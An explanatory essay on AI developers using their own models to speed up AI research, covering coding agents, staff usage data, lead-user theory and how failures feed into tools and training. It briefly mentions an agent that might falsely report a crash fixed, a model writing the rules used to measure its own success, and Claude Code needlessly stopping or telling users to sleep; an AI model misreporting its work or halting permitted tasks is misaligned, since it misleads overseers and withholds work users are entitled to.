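# How AI developers use their own models to speed up AI research

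## What it means for an AI developer to use its own models

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build large AI models, and their own engineers and researchers use these models in their work, often before release. This is called internal use. For example, an engineer at Anthropic who has to repair a piece of training software will often give the job to Claude, the company's model, sometimes in a version that has not yet been released. Much of the work done this way is AI R&D, the research and engineering that produce new AI models, so a model in internal use helps to make its successor.

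Software companies have long run their own unfinished products, a practice called dogfooding. The New Republic traces the first recorded use of the word to 1988, when the Microsoft executive Paul Maritz emailed a colleague about a product that badly needed users. GeekWire's *Eat your own dog food* (2025), which relies on Maritz's recollection, identifies the product as LAN Manager, networking software that had no customers and a strong rival in Novell, so Maritz's team had to use it themselves. Brian Valentine, who led the engineers, set up an internal server named "dogfood", and the name remained in use.

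AI developers' use of their own models differs from the older practice of companies using their own products, because a language model can write part of the software that trains the next language model. LAN Manager connected computers but could not write its own next version.

### How a frontier model is made

Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, divides their development into stages. Staff first collect and clean the data, removing duplicates and harmful material. The model then processes billions or trillions of examples in pretraining, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections whenever its output is wrong. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge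 but needs further training for most uses.

In post-training, developers fine-tune the base model on selected examples of good work, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward signal strengthens the behavior that led to good results. The reward sometimes comes from human ratings. For mathematics and code, it can often come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a paper on training models for software work, describes the dominant way to build coding agents as fine-tuning on selected records of agents at work, followed by reinforcement learning from the results of running the code.

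Developers alternate post-training with evaluation until the model does what they want. Some evaluations use tasks from AI R&D. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5, its best model in November 2025, on training language models and writing kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. It also surveyed staff who had used the model. After post-training and evaluation, developers connect the model to an interface and other software and deploy the resulting system to customers or their own staff.

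The stages of training overlap in practice, and a recent addition called midtraining gives a fair picture of the daily work. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) is an open recipe for this stage, which comes between pretraining and post-training. In it, the base model processes hundreds of billions of tokens (fragments of words) from long texts and records of agents at work. The research team had to decide how the training code should treat replies from tools, which appear in the records although no model wrote them. It also tried different learning rates, which set how large each adjustment to the model is, and different shares of old pretraining data in the mix. To test whether midtraining helped, the team gave one copy of a base model 500 billion tokens of it, then put that copy and an untouched one through identical fine-tuning. The midtrained copy scored between 3.5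 and 7 points higher on three versions of SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems. Cheaper measurements on the base models did not reliably predict the scores after fine-tuning, so the team had to pay for the full comparison.

That one project involves writing code, running experiments, and choosing what to try and which measurement to trust. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) finds the same mix of work across the field. According to the paper, designing an experiment largely means writing and debugging code and assembling datasets. Running it may only require starting a program, but a large training run uses many machines, and someone has to watch for signs of failure and step in during the run. Choices matter most at the start, when a team picks an idea to test, and at the end, when it decides how valuable the result was.

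The research group Epoch AI, in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), sorts more than sixty of these tasks by stage of the research cycle: decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate. It decided against sorting them by training stage, partly because a task such as writing experiment code is part of nearly every training stage. OpenAI later used the same six headings in *Research acceleration* (2026) to classify what its researchers ask of their agents. Both OpenAI and Anthropic report that people still do the deciding.

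### Coding agents

Someone whose program crashes can paste the error message into a chatbot and get a suggested correction. The person copies the correction into the editor, runs the program again, and returns to the chatbot with the next error. The model works only from the text the person chooses to paste and does not edit or run the program itself.

A coding agent removes the person from the middle of that exchange. It is a model connected to tools that let it read, write, run and test code over many steps. *The End of Code Review* (2026) lists OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code among the leading examples. In the research prototype that *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) presents, the central loop takes 18 lines of code. On each pass, the program queries the model for the next action. If the model calls a tool, for instance to search the files or run the tests,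 the program runs the tool and passes the output back to the model. If the model returns "finish", the loop ends and the user gets the final answer. A cap on the number of passes keeps the loop from running forever.

Older coding assistants inside an editor also received some of the surrounding code, but the editor selected it in advance, whereas an agent can search the code itself. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agent use on the code-sharing site GitHub, gives the example of an agent adding a feature. The agent explores the existing code, edits it until it compiles, using the compiler's error messages as a guide, and then revises it until the tests pass.

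Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It gives the model a list of available tools and recognises when the model's output is a request to use one. An agent can fail because of either the model or the harness. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) also lists overfitting to a fixed harness among the known problems of training agents, which means that a model becomes dependent on one tool format and does worse with another. The developers of KAT-Coder-V2.5 therefore trained it with several harnesses.

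### From copied snippets to delegated work

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* briefly traces how the company's own work habits changed. Until 2023, its staff wrote code and documents the way people at any technology company did. Then they began to use early chatbots for short snippets, which they copied into their text editors.

Claude Code started in that period as a side project of Boris Cherny, who joined Anthropic in September 2024. He describes its origin in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer* (2026). He wanted to learn how outside programs connect to Claude, so he spent a couple of days building the simplest tool he could, which ran in the terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. When he asked it what music he was listening to, it wrote a small program in a language he did not know and used that to query his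 music player. Colleagues who sat near him tried the prototype first, then others did, and within weeks much of the company was using it daily. This is the inventor's own account of his product, and the interviewer, Casey Newton, discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but the chronology seems plausible.

Anthropic released Claude Code to customers in February 2025 as a limited preview. In the announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, the company already called it "indispensable for our team" and told customers they would be getting the same tools its staff used to build Claude. Anthropic benefits commercially if customers believe its own engineers depend on the product, so "indispensable" may overstate how much they do.

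Early users supervised the agent closely. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu recalled that she used to read every permission request carefully and often refused, asking whether the agent had checked a particular file. By July 2026 she was giving it whole features to build. Anthropic's agents now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. Researchers at OpenAI, where the equivalent tool is Codex, use agents throughout the day and often run several at once, according to the company's September 2026 account.

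### One failure, two routes

Internal use could bring better models sooner in two ways, and an incident Anthropic describes shows both. A routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time until it had isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash, and confirmed a fix.

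The agent could instead have blamed the wrong setting and said the problem was solved, and the jobs would have crashed again an hour later.

The feedback route turns failures noticed in internal use into a better tool or a better next model. It begins with an engineer who knows the cluster and can work out what went wrong. Perhaps the harness cut the log short, so the model never received the line that mentioned the flag. That is a fault in the tool, and the people who maintain it work at the same company and can repair it without training a model. Anthropic's launch announcement listed repairs of this kind among its plans for the following weeks, including more reliable tool calls and support for long-running commands. Wu says that when the product can't do something her team wants, they fix the product rather than work around it.

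If instead the model had the whole log and drew the wrong conclusion from it, changes to the harness may help a little, but training is the more lasting remedy. Developers can rebuild the incident as a practice task, with the faulty flag in place and an automatic check that the job runs to the end. They can use the task to test whether the next model does better, or use it in reinforcement learning to reward attempts that get the job running. KAT-Coder's developers build tasks on this principle from existing software projects, checking that each repair makes the failing tests pass without breaking those that already passed. They also turn some near misses into training material by having the reasoning regenerated without hints.

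It is harder to tell how directly Anthropic or OpenAI turn their own staff's failed sessions into such tasks. When Anthropic launched Claude Code, it wrote that it wanted to learn how developers use Claude for coding "to inform future model improvements", which could mean anything from reading complaints to building training environments.

In the labour route, models speed up the arrival of the next model by doing AI R&D work. The failed session contributes nothing to this. The engineer has lost the time spent on the agent and must now find the flag by hand, while every experiment that depended on those jobs waits. If a session succeeds, the engineer moves on to other work, the jobs restart, the experiments finish earlier, and a team learns earlier whether its idea belongs in the main training run. Whether this brings the next model forward depends on what else was holding it up. A quick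 repair gains little if the team was also waiting for chips or a decision.

So a failure that takes up an engineer's time on the labour route can also help improve the next model through the feedback route. If the next model learns to find the flag, the routes join, because a job that used to need an engineer's attention no longer does. Either route can also exist alone. Microsoft had only the feedback route with LAN Manager. An AI developer whose staff rented a competitor's agent would get the labour but could not retrain the model. Cherny suggests that Anthropic saw the connection early on. He told Newton that if the company was going to make a product at all, it needed to be related to coding, because that "helps us build better coding models" and also helps the company study safety.

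### The question of order

An AI developer's staff mostly notice models' failures at the work they do themselves, and much of that work is AI R&D. If both routes work, models might become good at AI R&D before they become good at auditing accounts or running a warehouse, and each improvement would help to produce the next. This raises the question of whether AI will take over AI R&D before it takes over most other work.

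Epoch AI notes that many experts expect full automation of AI research to speed up AI progress enormously. Chan and colleagues write that the order in which capabilities arrive can matter as much as the pace. Their examples include offensive capabilities that arrive before the defences against them, and workers who lose their jobs faster than they can retrain. If AI R&D is automated before other work, a few companies could have something close to an automated laboratory while most workplaces, and the institutions that would have to respond, have changed little.

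People at Anthropic have described the order in which occupations are automated in two ways. Cherny calls engineering "an early indicator of what happens everywhere else", which implies that software comes first and other occupations are already set to follow. *When AI builds itself* goes further. In its most ambitious scenario, systems that can do AI R&D on their own have skills that transfer to the rest of science and begin to transform other fields, so automating AI R&D becomes a cause of the later automation. Cherny could be right about the order even if that causal claim is wrong.

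Whether AI has taken over an occupation also depends on what counts as taking over. Epoch AI rates each task on its list from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. An occupation's tasks can fall near both ends of this scale, and this seems true of AI R&D. It includes writing a great deal of code that a machine can check, which may be among the first tasks people hand over, and deciding which research should get a large share of the company's computing power, which may be among the last.

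## Why a developer's staff are its first and most demanding users

Both routes begin when staff use a model for their own tasks, so a lot depends on how much work they give it and how hard that work is. An AI developer's employees use its models under conditions that few customers share.

A developer's staff can start using a model before its release. The Decoder (2026) reports that in March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees how much a model called Mythos Preview had raised their output, so they had already used it enough to judge. Outsiders tend to have less access. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. It could review performance data for unreleased models but, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves. METR's *Frontier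 Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR permission to use their most capable internal models.

Staff also don't have to worry about what their usage costs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's study of how people use its coding agent Codex, reports that the company puts no limit on how much its employees use its models. Customers pay by subscription or by the amount of text the model processes, so setting five agents to work on one problem costs them something. It costs staff almost nothing, and some routinely work this way. One Anthropic researcher ran many copies of Claude at once, each exploring a different approach to the same problem, and compared this to having "a million horses" instead of a faster car.

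They are also well placed to judge the results. A security engineer at Anthropic recalled Claude proposing a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", something a talented junior engineer might suggest. Someone with less experience might have accepted it. Expertise seems to help the agent as well. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that the more people knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction and the more often the session succeeded. Job titles mattered much less, and on coding tasks people in every major occupation succeeded nearly as often as software engineers. So the advantage of an AI developer's staff probably comes more from knowing their own training code and experiments well than from being engineers.

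Finally, staff can change the tool. Customers can complain, switch to a competitor, or write reusable instructions for the agent (OpenAI calls these skills), but they can't decide what goes into OpenAI's official version of Codex or add a new kind of task to the next model's training.

### Lead users

Companies deciding what to build next usually ask typical customers. Von Hippel (1986), in *Lead Users*, argued that this works badly when products change fast, because most people have no experience of the needs they will soon have. He proposed asking a special group of customers instead, whom he called a "need-forecasting laboratory".

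Von Hippel (1988), in *Predicting the Source of Innovation*, defines lead users by two traits. They have a need that will become general in their market, months or years before most others do, and they stand to benefit a great deal from a solution. Their experience is relevant to the future market because they have the need early. Since they would benefit so much, they have likely already tried to solve the problem, and a manufacturer may find that they have a working prototype as well as a description of the problem.

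Von Hippel and his colleague Glen Urban tried the idea on software for designing printed circuit boards, which hold and connect electronic components. Engineers were packing more and more onto each board, so the researchers looked for companies that were far along this trend and unhappy with the available software. Of 136 people who completed a screening questionnaire, 38 fell into a group that fitted the definition. Their boards averaged about seven layers of wiring, compared with four for everyone else. In this group, 87% had built their own design software, compared with only 1% of the others.

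The researchers then brought together experts from five of these companies and asked them to design the best possible system, using only features that at least one of them had already built. They asked a wider sample of users to rank this design against three alternatives. Of the 71 who gave usable answers, 78.6% ranked the lead users' design first and 4.9% chose the best commercial product. The lead users' design still ranked ahead of that product when its stated price was twice as high.

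Another alternative was a system that a lead user had built to lay out boards curved into three-dimensional shapes, which can fit the odd spaces inside very compact products. Most users had no practical use for it, and 6.5% ranked it first. Von Hippel included it to catch respondents who simply liked exotic technology. He also acknowledged that lead users' needs typically differ slightly from those of the later market. In this case, a company that copied everything its lead users built would have sold software that most users had no use for.

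An AI developer employs its own lead users, whereas von Hippel had to find his by telephone. In *Embedded lead users*, Schweisfurth and Raasch (2015) studied employees in the mountaineering equipment industry who were lead users of their employer's products. These employees, loosely speaking the climbers on staff, did more than their colleagues to learn what the market needed, share that knowledge and use it.

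An AI developer's engineers plainly fit the second half of von Hippel's definition of lead users. They gain a lot from a better coding agent, and Claude Code began as one employee's side project. The first half, that the rest of the market will come to need what these engineers need now, is harder to establish because it requires data on both groups.

### OpenAI's count of its own staff

Johnston and colleagues used records up to June 11, 2026 to compare OpenAI's workers with organisational users, who have business or enterprise accounts, and individual users, who have personal accounts, including free ones. Software classified the requests by type of task, so the researchers did not read the messages. They measured activity largely in output tokens, which are the tokens a model generates.

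Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) described the study as a report from OpenAI, Columbia, Duke and the University of Pennsylvania. That makes the study sound more independent than it is. OpenAI supplied the data and sells the product, and all six researchers list the company as an affiliation. Those from Columbia and Pennsylvania worked on the study as paid contractors.

| | OpenAI staff | Organisational users | Individual users |
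|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex in the past 28 days, among people active on Codex or ChatGPT | 97.9% | 17.3% | 0.7% |
| Codex's share of output tokens across both products | 99.8% | 63.3% | 16.5% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once during a week | 10.7% | 67.4% | 63.9% |
| Codex users who used at least one skill during a week | 96.2% | 30.4% | 25.7% |

The very large gap in the first row is partly a result of who is being compared. Individual users include everyone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe or help with homework. Codex had more than 5 million weekly users at the start of June, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), so the 0.7% mostly reflects how many people use ChatGPT for other things. It makes more sense to compare engineers at OpenAI with engineers at customer firms, who do broadly similar work. That difference is still large.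 The average engineer at OpenAI generated 99% of their tokens with Codex, compared with 26.8% for the average engineer at a customer firm.

The 99.8% is also easy to misread because it is a share of all the tokens OpenAI's staff generated, so heavy users dominate it. Suppose nine employees each generate 1,000 tokens in ChatGPT, and a tenth employee runs agents that generate a million in Codex. Codex then accounts for more than 99% of the total, even though nine of the ten employees never used it. The real distribution is much less lopsided. *How agents are transforming work* (2026), a summary OpenAI published alongside the study, puts Codex's share at more than 85% for the average worker, which better describes how a typical employee works.

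Even then, using Codex is not quite the same as delegating to an agent. In the week before June 11, only about 60% of Codex turns (a turn is one request and the resulting work) involved any outside tool, and about 22% of ChatGPT turns did too.

Runtime gives a better sense of how much work staff hand over. On June 11 the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours. One active user in a hundred had it running for more than about 71 hours a day.

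A person can exceed 24 hours of agent time in a day because the researchers added up the running time of all agents, even those that ran simultaneously. Somebody who keeps seven agents busy for ten hours accumulates 70 hours. Runs that start in the evening and continue overnight also count in full towards the day they started. A total of 71 hours is equivalent to about three agents running nonstop for 24 hours.

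The measure includes some waiting, though. It counts gaps of up to 30 minutes between an agent's responses, for instance while a slow set of tests runs, but leaves out longer ones because they usually mean the agent was waiting for its user. It also excludes automated batch jobs. So the 71 hours are time agents spent in the middle of a task. They don't measure how long a person would have needed for the same work, or how good the work was.

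Running several agents at once is normal at OpenAI. Nearly 29% of staff who use Codex ran five or more at once at some point during the week, while about two thirds of customers never ran two. A person supervising five agents spends much of the day assigning and checking work, and will run into problems that someone with one agent rarely has, such as two agents changing the same file.

Staff probably also give their agents harder tasks, but the study's difficulty estimates cover only a sample of individual users who had let OpenAI train on their data. The share of these users who sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. OpenAI published no equivalent figure for its own employees.

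### What Anthropic's staff reported

Anthropic studied its staff ten months earlier, in August 2025, when its best available models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and used an automated tool to analyse 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from that February and August. The study relied mostly on what staff said they thought, whereas OpenAI counted tokens and hours.

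In a survey, Anthropic staff estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work on average, up from 28% a year before. They also thought it raised their productivity by 50%, up from 20%. More than half said they used it every day for debugging, and 37% said they used it daily to build new features.

These averages look more exact than they are. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire behind them, offered answers in bands of 20 percentage points, such as "40-60%", and the top band for productivity was anything above 100%. Anyone calculating an average has to choose a number to represent each band. The figures for the previous year also depend on what people remembered about their work 12 months earlier. The first question asked for the respondent's name, so employees may have been reluctant to tell their employer that its main product isn't useful.

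Selection bias may have pushed the figures in the same direction. About half of the respondents answered a post in the company's chat channels, and the rest were among 207 people the researchers contacted directly, 31% of whom replied. Anthropic acknowledges these problems and warns that people with strong opinions about Claude, good or bad, were probably more likely to take part.

Staff also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it, such as interactive dashboards, documentation, and small repairs that people would normally put off. If staff used Claude for 59% of their work and 27% of that was extra, then roughly a sixth of everything they did was extra, which would account for about half of the reported 50% gain. The averages are too rough to make this calculation reliable, but it suggests that staff were taking on additional work as well as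 finishing their old workload faster.

METR (2026) drew a similar distinction when it surveyed 349 technical workers about AI tools. It asked how much more value they were creating, because a question about speed can give a different answer once AI changes which tasks people take on. For example, someone might use AI to quickly build a dashboard that would have taken days by hand, but the dashboard may be worth very little.

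However, some of the extra work is directly relevant to AI R&D. Anthropic's pretraining team used Claude Code mainly to build new features (54.6% of its use), and much of this was running additional experiments. Extra experiments could lead to a better model, which nicer charts probably can't do.

The transcripts suggest that staff were giving Claude harder work and supervising it less. Between February and August, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from about 10 to 21 per transcript, while the number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Planning and designing code grew from 1% of use to nearly 10%. These percentages are shares of a sample, so they show how the mix of tasks changed, not the total amount of work.

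Even so, more than half of respondents said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work, though some may have taken the phrase to mean that no checking was needed at all. In interviews, engineers said they handed over tasks that were easy to check, self-contained or boring, and kept design decisions and anything that called for "taste". Some people reported spending more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to clean up its code. These less flattering results deserve more trust than the 50% figure, since employees were under pressure to give favorable answers.

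### Ahead of the market, or in a different one

The best evidence that OpenAI's staff are ahead of the market, as the first half of von Hippel's definition requires, comes from Johnston and colleagues. They noticed that AI use within OpenAI in the second half of 2025 looked much like use at outside organisations in mid-2026. In both cases, engineers relied on agents for a large part of their AI use, while people in other jobs still mostly used the chatbot. That would put OpenAI six months to a year ahead, which is about the lead that von Hippel had in mind.

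The resemblance between a developer's staff and its customers might not last. At OpenAI, lawyers and recruiters went from hardly using Codex in January 2026 to depending on it by the end of April. At customer firms, the average legal user generated 1.9% of their tokens with Codex in June, though that may change. The heaviest-using customers may be following OpenAI while the rest lag further behind. OpenAI reports that the top tenth of firms by usage generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that 95% of the company's own employees make weekly use of plugins, which connect the agent to other software, compared with 21% of users at the heaviest-using firms and 9% at typical ones.

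Customers may also follow the same pattern of use as a developer's staff without having the same needs. Much of what OpenAI's staff do with Codex is common elsewhere. They configure systems, find bugs and try to understand code that someone else wrote, and a fix that helps them with any of this will help customers too. But they use Codex more for research, and less for writing ordinary software, than organisational users do. Anthropic's teams also vary in how closely their needs match those of customers. Its security team mostly used Claude Code to understand unfamiliar code, which security teams at banks and hospitals also have to do. Its pretraining team ran extra training experiments, which very few companies will ever need to do, so an agent tuned to that job would be of little use to most customers.

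Staff feedback is also weak on price. When Von Hippel asked respondents how likely they were to buy the lead users' design at different prices, their interest dropped from 63% at $100,000 to 38% at $200,000. Employees who don't pay for tokens can't give an AI developer that kind of information. They may come to depend on ways of working that customers would find far too expensive, such as running seven agents all day.

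A developer's staff therefore fit the concept of lead users well for coding agents, because they adopt these tools early, benefit greatly from them and share many needs with other programmers. The concept fits less well the closer their work gets to training models, and it gives no reason to treat them as lead users of tools for accountants or nurses.

### Free tokens and keen employers

Even if these figures are accurate, they may not show that the tools are good. If a company sells a product, gives its employees unlimited tokens for it and encourages them to use it more, use will be high whether or not the product is good. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* (2026) makes this point, noting that no independent party has verified the figures and that OpenAI was preparing for a possible stock market listing.

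The article is wrong to claim that the study does not address whether OpenAI encouraged its staff. Johnston and colleagues write that the rapid change between December 2025 and April 2026 coincided with an internal effort to spread Codex, including training sessions. They call OpenAI an "unusually favorable environment" that does not represent the typical organisation, but argue that it shows what use could look like once cost, training and reluctance no longer limit it.

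Encouragement probably explains part of the increase, especially outside engineering. In legal and recruiting, Codex's share of output tokens rose from about 20% to 75% within a month, during the training sessions. The tool was also improving then, and the data can't show how much each factor contributed.

Free tokens are a weaker explanation. Through August 2025, ChatGPT was still the default tool for work at OpenAI, and the average worker used Codex for less than 10% of their tokens. By December, the average engineer had moved most of their use to Codex, and the main rise in other departments came later. Codex was presumably free to staff throughout, so its price can't explain why they switched when they did. Better models and tools are the obvious candidates. Free tokens probably do explain the heaviest use, since few people would run 71 hours of agents a day if they had to pay for each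 one.

Some evidence also comes from people whose employers don't sell AI models. In a study by METR (2026), developers submitted tasks that they might then have to complete without AI, and between 30% and 50% of them said they held some tasks back because they did not want to do them without AI. These developers had nothing to gain from flattering a vendor, so a real preference for working with AI exists outside the companies that make it.

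Token counts become harder to interpret once a company rewards people for them. In April 2026 Meta introduced a leaderboard that tracks how many tokens each team consumes, The Next Web reports. A team can climb it by doing more work with AI or by wasting tokens. Staff reportedly call it "Claudeonomics", which suggests that at least some of the tokens came from Anthropic's Claude. For that part of its work, Meta would get the AI's labour but not the feedback that helps a developer improve its own models.

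High use is stronger evidence for the first step of the feedback route than for any part of the labour route. People who run agents for hours every day on work they understand will see many failures, even if some of that work was not worth doing. The labour route requires them to finish useful research sooner, which neither tokens nor hours of runtime measure. The median researcher at OpenAI generated 56 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, but OpenAI's research plainly did not become 56 times faster.

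## How internal use changes the tool and the next model

Heavy internal use exposes many failures, but a failure leads to an improvement only if someone hears about it, works out the cause, and changes the harness, a test set, or the training of the next model. Nearly all the public evidence about these steps comes from the companies' own engineering posts and launch announcements, which also advertise their products.

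### From a complaint to a diagnosis

Anthropic's staff call their version of dogfooding "ant fooding". Much of the company's discussion happens on Slack, a workplace messaging service, in channels that all employees can read. Wu told Willison that a team can set Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works inside Slack, to watch a channel for bug reports. The agent drafts a fix for each one and alerts the engineer who last changed the relevant code. She was describing a product that Anthropic had just launched, and she did not say what share of Anthropic's own bug reports are handled this way.

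User feedback reveals only some failures. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that it is sparse, leans towards severe problems, and rarely explains why something failed. Session logs fill part of the gap. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes a researcher who wanted to know how much more the new model got done per turn during early testing. The model wrote simple text-matching rules to count clarifying questions, pleased and displeased replies, and signs of progress, then ran them over all the session logs. OpenAI concluded that people were happier with the new model and had to answer fewer questions from it. The measure is crude because it counts a user who types "that's wrong" but misses one who gives up and repairs the code by hand, and because the model under test wrote the rules.

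Diagnosing a failure is often the hard part, because the model, the harness or the test can cause the same symptom. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some results were impossible to reproduce exactly. The same model scored 95% after those faults were fixed and it ran in a less restrictive harness. Using the original failures as training material would have directed effort at weaknesses the model mostly didn't have. Anthropic's rule is not to take a score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts.

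### Release gates

New Claude Code features go first to everyone at Anthropic and to a few early customers whom the team asks for blunt criticism. According to Wu, the team releases a feature to the public only after it meets an internal threshold for how many people use it and how many keep using it. She says the threshold is clear enough that every engineer knows what to aim for. Anthropic has not published the threshold or the number of features that fail to meet it.

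Retention is a better test than asking colleagues whether they like a feature. They may try it out of politeness, but probably won't still be using it a month later. The waiting period also gives the team time to find problems. For example, Anthropic used auto mode internally from January 2026 and released it to customers on 24 March. In auto mode, a second model checks whether each of the agent's actions is safe before allowing it.

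However, the threshold only works for features that people can choose to ignore. Users can't opt out of a change to how the harness stores old messages, or a new line in the instructions it sends to the model, because they don't know it is there. Such a change can make the product worse without lowering any particular feature's retention, so the team has to catch it some other way.

### Turning failures into tests

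Claude Code's developers at first made quick changes based on feedback from employees and outside users. They later added automated tests, first for narrow matters such as concise answers and correct file edits, then for habits such as over-engineering (writing more elaborate code than the task needs). Anthropic advises other teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple test tasks drawn from real failures.

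The crashed training jobs described earlier, with the faulty debugging flag left in place, would make a good test of this sort. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each test, to prove that the task is possible and that the grader accepts a correct answer. The team would also have to run the test several times, because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. A model that finds the flag 75% of the time has only about a 42% chance (0.75³) of finding it three times in a row.

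At first the model should fail most of the new tests, since they are meant to show what it can't yet do. Once the model passes a test nearly every time, the team moves that test to a regression suite, which the team reruns to check that later changes don't bring the failure back. Wu's team does something similar with its automated code reviewer. When a faulty change causes an incident, the team adjusts the reviewer to catch that kind of fault and adds the change to a test set.

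Some complaints are about how Claude Code behaves more than how capable it is. Users dislike it when Claude Code tells them to go to sleep, or stops after two parts of a five-part job to ask whether it should continue. The team writes tests for these complaints in order of priority, though Wu admits that coverage is incomplete. Such tests need to include both cases where the model should do something and cases where it shouldn't. When Anthropic built tests for web search in its chat product, it included questions that call for a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. A team that tested only the first kind could end up with a model that searches for almost everything.

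Anthropic writes that the tests can also become the "highest-bandwidth communication channel" between product and research teams, because they give researchers a number to improve. A failure in an engineer's session can therefore influence the next model even if no record of the session enters the training data. How often this happens is unclear. When Willison asked how closely the Claude Code team works with the people who train the models, Wu replied in general terms that they meet often to discuss what the next generation should be able to do. She also said that once a new model exists, her team runs its whole test set to check that the model can replace the old one.

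### Quick repairs and slow ones

The quickest way to fix a problem is usually to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness sends to the model with every request. An engineer can rewrite a line in minutes and ship it the same week. Changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, requires suitable data, more training and another round of evaluation, so those fixes often have to wait for the next release.

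A developer may address the same fault in both the current tool and the next model. When Anthropic evaluated Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two configurations of one model, it found that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors. The company largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt of its chat product, and said it was working on the underlying behavior in training for future releases. This fault was found in formal evaluations rather than through staff use, but the sequence is the same. The prompt change protects only people who use the chat product, so businesses that build their own software on the model benefit when the weights change.

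Prompt repairs also go out of date. Claude Code's system prompt once told the model always to verify changes to a user interface. That was usually good advice, but Wu says it wasted effort on changes such as replacing one word. Her colleague Thariq Shihipar found that giving examples had helped models of the Opus 4 generation but made newer ones less inventive. The team has cut the prompt by 80% for its most capable models and kept the full version for older ones. So most of the instructions engineers had built up for one generation were useless or harmful to the next. The tests have lasted better because the team can run old tests on new models.

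### Codex in the making of Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and called it "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". According to OpenAI, the Codex team used early versions of the model to debug its training, manage its deployment, and diagnose test results. Researchers used Codex to monitor the training run, track patterns during it, and analyze the quality of the model's interactions with users. Codex also proposed fixes and built applications that let researchers see how the new model behaved differently from earlier ones.

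Engineers meanwhile used Codex to adapt the harness to the new model. When users began to run into strange faults, they used Codex to find errors in how the harness presented context to the model. They also used it to find out why the system so rarely reused text it had already processed, since processing text again makes requests slower and more expensive. These cases combine the feedback route and the labour route, because the faults users ran into showed engineers what to repair and the model did part of the repair work. The repairs were made to the harness, so they would have reached users without any change to the model's weights.

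Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) says it is an overstatement to claim that Codex built itself, as some headlines did, because other software companies already use AI to manage deployments, debug and handle test results. This seems right, since OpenAI gives no example of the model deciding what to train on or which research idea to pursue.

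OpenAI also did not estimate how much later the model would have arrived without this help. The closest its account comes to a measurement is that Codex summarised the main findings from thousands of data points in under three minutes, after a data scientist had worked with it to build the data pipelines. The benchmark results don't show how much Codex helped either, because any part of the improvement could have come from research that would have gone ahead anyway. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work in the terminal, compared with 64.0% for its predecessor, but it gained only 0.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. The announcement was also meant to sell a coding agent, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to say it had used the agent to build the next one.

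### What the companies disclose about training on sessions

A developer can train a model on recorded sessions by having it imitate those that went well, treating users' reactions as a reward, or rebuilding the situations as practice tasks. Sessions from the developer's own staff are convenient for this because they contain difficult work and no customer's private code.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, by the time a model goes on sale in the EU, the law requires companies to disclose whether they trained it on data from users' interactions with any of their products. In its disclosure for Claude Opus 5, *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), Anthropic writes that it "may also incorporate" data derived from its employees' use of internal-only model versions. This is the most direct public statement that staff use at Anthropic can affect the weights of a later model.

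Anthropic's disclosure is still very limited. "May" leaves open whether any data from staff sessions went into Opus 5, and "derived from" could cover full transcripts or only practice tasks based on them. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much data there was, how it chose the sessions, or whether the model improved as a result. It is clearer about its customers, whose chats and coding sessions it may use if they submit feedback or otherwise agree. Stanford CRFM's earlier *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists the company's own products and internal data generation among its data sources, but these categories are too broad to show whether staff sessions are included.

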